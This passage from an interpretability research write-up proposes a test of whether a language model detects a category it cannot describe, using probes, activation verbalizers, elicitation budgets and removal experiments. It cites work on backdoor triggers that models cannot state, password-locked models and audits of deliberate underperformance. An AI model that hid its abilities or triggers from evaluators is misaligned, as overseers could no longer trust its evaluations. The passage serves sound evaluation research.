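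The experiment covered only one kind of model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the secret. Probes also identified the word almost perfectly from the hiding models' activations, but they may have detected differences between the copies rather than the concept itself. Still, if the messaging company trained an oracle on a model it had already fine-tuned on scam messages, the oracle could become worst at reporting what those messages had in common. An oracle trained on the original model worked better in this experiment.

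### Whether translation removes the limit

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that a verbalizer can report what a model cannot. They chose three properties that help predict the next word but assistants are probably not trained to report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for each property in 32 ways, giving it either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations at four to eight random positions. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

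Qwen did worse when asked directly, so this result goes beyond finding something that the model had not mentioned. But the researchers varied only the wording of the question, so worked examples or further training might have closed the gap. The verbalizer was a copy of Qwen3-8B with extra training, which suggests that Qwen could learn to report these properties. That training began with summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, so the verbalizer may also have learned from Claude how to infer them. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger model could name these properties without access to Qwen's activations.

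The translator can be a different model from the one it reads. Li and colleagues had little success with translators from a different model family, but later training methods worked better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model read Llama-3.1-8B's activations slightly better than a Llama translator did. The description therefore need not be limited to the words available to the model under study, since the company could choose a translator with a richer vocabulary or train one on more kinds of text.

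Translators therefore reduce the number of states that go undescribed, but their descriptions are limited by what they have learned to say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. Their example is a backdoor whose trigger the model cannot state, although other methods can detect it in the activations. The ages, languages and secret words in these studies all had names that the translators knew. For the small-favours tactic, a translator would have to compose a description such as "a stranger doing favours to create an obligation" instead of writing "a friendly message". No study has tested whether a translator can do this for a harmful category without a name.

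## How to test for detection without description

To test whether a model can detect a category it cannot describe, researchers need a category whose rule they know but have never told the model. They could start with a harmless category that resembles the small-favours tactic, then repeat the test on the tactic itself.

### Building the category

Suppose every message mentions two things that the sender did for the reader. A message belongs to the category if the second took more effort than the first:

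- In the category: "I held the lift for you on Monday. On Tuesday I drove you to the airport."
- Outside the category: "I drove you to the airport on Monday. On Tuesday I held the lift for you."

The two messages contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that only counts words cannot tell them apart. The category has no common name, but a person can state its rule in one sentence. If the model fails to state the rule, that is not because the rule is impossible to describe.

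People should judge which favour in each pair took more effort, and the researchers should drop any pair on which the judges disagree. The test messages should mention favours that never appear in training. Otherwise a probe could memorise that messages ending with a trip to the airport belong to the category.

A single rule could give an unusual result, so the researchers should repeat the test with a few dozen rules and report every result. They should include any rule the model states immediately, because replacing it with a harder one would hide that result.

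### Checking that the model uses the rule

The researchers next fine-tune the model to end its replies with "Best wishes" when the favours grow and "Kind regards" when they shrink. The training data doesn't include an explanation of the difference. Sherburn and colleagues first tried to teach GPT-3 their rules without fine-tuning, using reworded prompts, up to 128 examples and written reasoning. None of these helped much, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples did.

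To check that the sign-off depends on the rule, the researchers swap the favours in new messages and see whether the sign-off changes. They also test kinds of change that were absent from training, such as adding a third sentence. No number of checks can prove that the model follows exactly the intended rule. As Sherburn and colleagues point out, a model that seems to respond only to the word "lizard" might also respond to a made-up word that nobody has tested. They therefore aimed for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of change left out of training.

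If the model falls short of that, the researchers should compare each description with its actual sign-offs as well as with the intended rule.

### Setting an elicitation budget

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They explain that nobody can fully prove a model lacks an ability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has found. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not.

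An elicitation budget sets out in advance how hard the researchers will try. The amounts in this table are invented:

| Method | Budget |
|---|---|
| Varied prompts | 300 descriptions, from 30 different questions |
| Examples | Up to 100 labelled messages in the prompt |
| Training on descriptions | 1,000 correct descriptions of other rules |
| Training by trial and error | 10,000 attempts, with a reward for each description that works |

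Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much effort such methods need. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the ability, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Examples with many mistakes gave worse results, no matter how many the researchers used. Training on one kind of problem could also recover the ability on others, so training a model on correct descriptions of other rules might help it state this one.

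Testers who stop trying to get a description too early can wrongly conclude that the model cannot give one. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) studied models with hidden triggers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored at most 0.008 out of 1 on a measure of whether they could state their triggers. After trial-and-error training that rewarded them for proposing triggers that worked, they scored between 0.54 and 1. However, one model also proposed many phrases that worked but were not the implanted trigger, so this kind of training may partly teach a model to search for an answer.

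Relying on one method is also risky. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the same self-report adapter to eight fine-tuned models, and its rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100% across them.

The budget turns "cannot" into a bound. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 failures, p_max is about 1%. For GPT-3's 200 failed attempts to state its rule, p_max would be about 1.5% if the attempts were independent. The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind, not to untried prompts or to the model after more training.

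The researchers should check whether a description comes only from reading the labelled messages by giving the same messages and training to a second model that never learned the sign-offs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. If the second model describes the rule equally well here, the description is still useful to a reviewer, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

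### Scoring the descriptions

The researchers give each description to a copy of the model that has not learned the sign-offs and ask it to sort new messages. This adapts the plug-in evaluation that Hewitt and colleagues used for invented words. A description should be at most 50 words and contain no labelled examples, because the copy could learn the rule from the examples instead.

Sorting is a stricter test than asking whether the model's explanation of a correct yes-or-no answer sounds sensible. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* scored detection and explanation separately. In one of its examples, the model judged that a request for a message encouraging suicide was harmful, but gave a typo and an unclear definition as its reasons. A fresh copy of the model that looked for typos would sort new messages badly.

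The score needs a lower reference point, the copy's performance with a description of an unrelated rule, and an upper one, its performance with the researchers' own description. If the copy does badly even with the researchers' description, it cannot apply the rule, and a low score with the model's description is little evidence that the description is wrong. People should also sort some messages using the model's description, in case it works only on models, as "lack" did.

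Among 300 descriptions, one may do well by luck, so the researchers should choose the best one using messages that are not in the final test.

### Training the probe

Researchers train the probe on labelled messages. Its input is the model's activation at the end of each message, before anyone asks a question about the message. They choose which layer to use from the training data alone. They should fix the probe, the budget and the analysis before they see the test results, and the people trying to obtain descriptions should not know the rule. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, cautions that a method's success after the answers are known is not strong evidence that it would have worked without them.

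The probe might detect the planned sign-off instead of the growing favours, just as a harm probe can detect a planned refusal. To find out which it detects, the researchers can train a second copy of the model with the sign-offs swapped and apply the first copy's probe to it. If the probe detects the planned sign-off, it should rank the messages the wrong way round.

### Checking what the probe adds

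**Random labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test of how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. They compared the results with a real task, identifying parts of speech from the activations of an early language model called ELMo:

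| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have done so largely by memorising words. For the favours, the researchers would give each one a random label and train the probe to predict the label of the first favour in the message.

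*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because the best model for random labels simply memorises them, so the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes used an untrained model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Testing on new favours protects more directly against memorising.

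**An untrained model.** Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers on the activations of networks with random weights, a baseline they credit to earlier work by Conneau and colleagues. On two grammar tasks, these classifiers scored within 3 and 8 percentage points of those using the best trained network. With only 1% of the training data, they did worse than giving each word its most common label. With plenty of data, the classifiers had probably memorised combinations of neighbouring words.

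An untrained model's score also depends on the task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes that distinguish true from false statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was 0.50–0.58 on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The untrained Olmo model scored much higher on harmful requests, probably because the wording of those requests revealed more about their labels.

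*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a probe's result on the trained model with its results on randomised copies of that model. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If the probe does better on the trained model than on all 99 randomised copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

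*Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier that researchers can build using only surface differences in the text of the two sets. Counting words doesn't help with the favours, so the classifier there could be a separate small language model trained on the same labelled messages as the probe.

**Another model's activations.** In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on the model's own activations generally did no better than probes on another model's. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so another model's activations could predict the result without any information specific to the first model.

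Among questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. The researchers did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned just to reverse the other model's result.

Simpler comparisons can also beat a probe. Xia and colleagues found that the average failure rate of five other models predicted better than any probe whether a model would fail to name a word. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, a probe on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini separated valid from invalid conclusions better than the probe on the small Qwen model (AUROC 0.990 compared with 0.964).

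### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses what a probe finds by removing that information and watching the model's behaviour. Removing one direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does clearly better than guessing the most common label.

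Removing the directions that encode broad parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, reduced its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. Restoring the parts of speech in another form and retraining the model's last step brought accuracy back, so the damage came mainly from losing that information. A probe also detected where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information made no difference, so BERT's later steps did not need it to predict words.

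Removing only one direction is not enough, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a simple example. Suppose a model stores the same number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can use the second copy. In Jiang's experiments on small models, new probes recovered the original accuracy after such a removal. Removing all the directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% relative to the unmodified models, while random removals of the same size reduced it by under 3%.

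This procedure removes only information that a linear probe can use. Removing it can damage related information, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two more precise methods. The researchers would check whether removing that information makes the sign-off unrelated to the order of the favours and leaves the rest of the reply normal.

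### A worked example

Suppose the final test has 1,000 messages in the category, standing in for harmful ones, and 1,000 outside it, standing in for harmless ones. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flags 50 of the harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 5%. For the fresh copies, they set this threshold on the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", so that a badly placed threshold does not make a good description look useless. All the results in this example are invented.

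| Detector | Harmful messages caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 78% | 75.4–80.6% |
| Probe on another model | 52% | 48.9–55.1% |
| Text-only baseline | 31% | 28.1–33.9% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 6% | 4.5–7.5% |
| Fresh copy with the researchers' description | 85% | 82.8–87.2% |
| Fresh copy with the model's best description | 12% | 10.0–14.0% |

For a share p of n messages, the interval is approximately

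p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the probe, this is 0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or 78% plus or minus 2.6 points.

The probe's detection rate was 66 percentage points higher than that of the model's best description. Because both detectors classified the same messages, the confidence interval for this gap depends on how often one caught a message that the other missed. If the probe alone caught 690 messages and the description alone caught 30, the interval is 62.7 to 69.3 points.

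Smaller gaps take more data to confirm. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) compared two detectors of harmful replies at a 5% false-alarm rate, on 508 replies whose written reasoning looked safe. One caught 38.4% and the other 42.1%. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the test could not show which detector was better.

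The intervals in the table are also too narrow if the messages resemble each other. Suppose the researchers wrote 50 templates and made 20 harmful messages from each. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the probe's interval widens from plus or minus 2.6 points to plus or minus 4.4. Villuri and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole argument patterns instead of single conclusions. The threshold adds uncertainty too, because it depends on only 50 false alarms.

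### What each result would mean

In the worked example, the model's description does little better than guessing, which would catch 5%. The researchers' description works well, so the fresh copy can apply the rule once someone states it. If removing the information also disrupts the sign-offs, the model detects and uses a category that it did not describe within the budget. Other results would lead to different conclusions:

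| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The model's description works as well as the probe | The model can describe the category. |
| The description works only after training | The first failure did not show an inability, though training may have taught the model the rule. |
| The text-only baseline matches the probe | The activations add nothing that a text classifier could not learn. |
| Another model's activations work equally well | The information is not specific to this model, and the other model may be able to describe the category. |
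| The probe works, but removal does not affect the sign-off | The model may not use the information the probe found, or may use another form of it. |
| The probe fails, but the sign-off follows the rule | The information is present, but at another layer or position or in a form the probe cannot use. |
| The researchers' own description fails | The fresh copy cannot apply the rule, so the test cannot score descriptions. |

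### Repeating the test with a real harm

To test the small-favours tactic, the messaging company would need fraud experts to write and label conversations, each paired with an innocent one that uses similar words. It would ask the model whether the reader should agree to the sender's last request, instead of teaching it a sign-off, and check whether the advice changes when an edit turns an innocent conversation into a manipulative one. The removal test would then measure the effect on this advice. The researchers would also have to count refusals separately from failed descriptions.

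The harmless version cannot replace this step, because success in describing the sign-off rule would be weak evidence that the model could describe the tactic. The model learned the rule from a few hundred fine-tuning examples, whereas a model would have picked up the tactic gradually from ordinary text. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly warns that the hidden abilities of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than abilities a model hides without being deliberately trained to.

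Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that the activations of six models separated numbers by number of digits, though only two of the models could identify the distinction when asked. Choo and colleagues compared probes with verbal answers and several text-only baselines. Both studies tested harmless properties, and no published study appears to have carried out every step for a harmful category.
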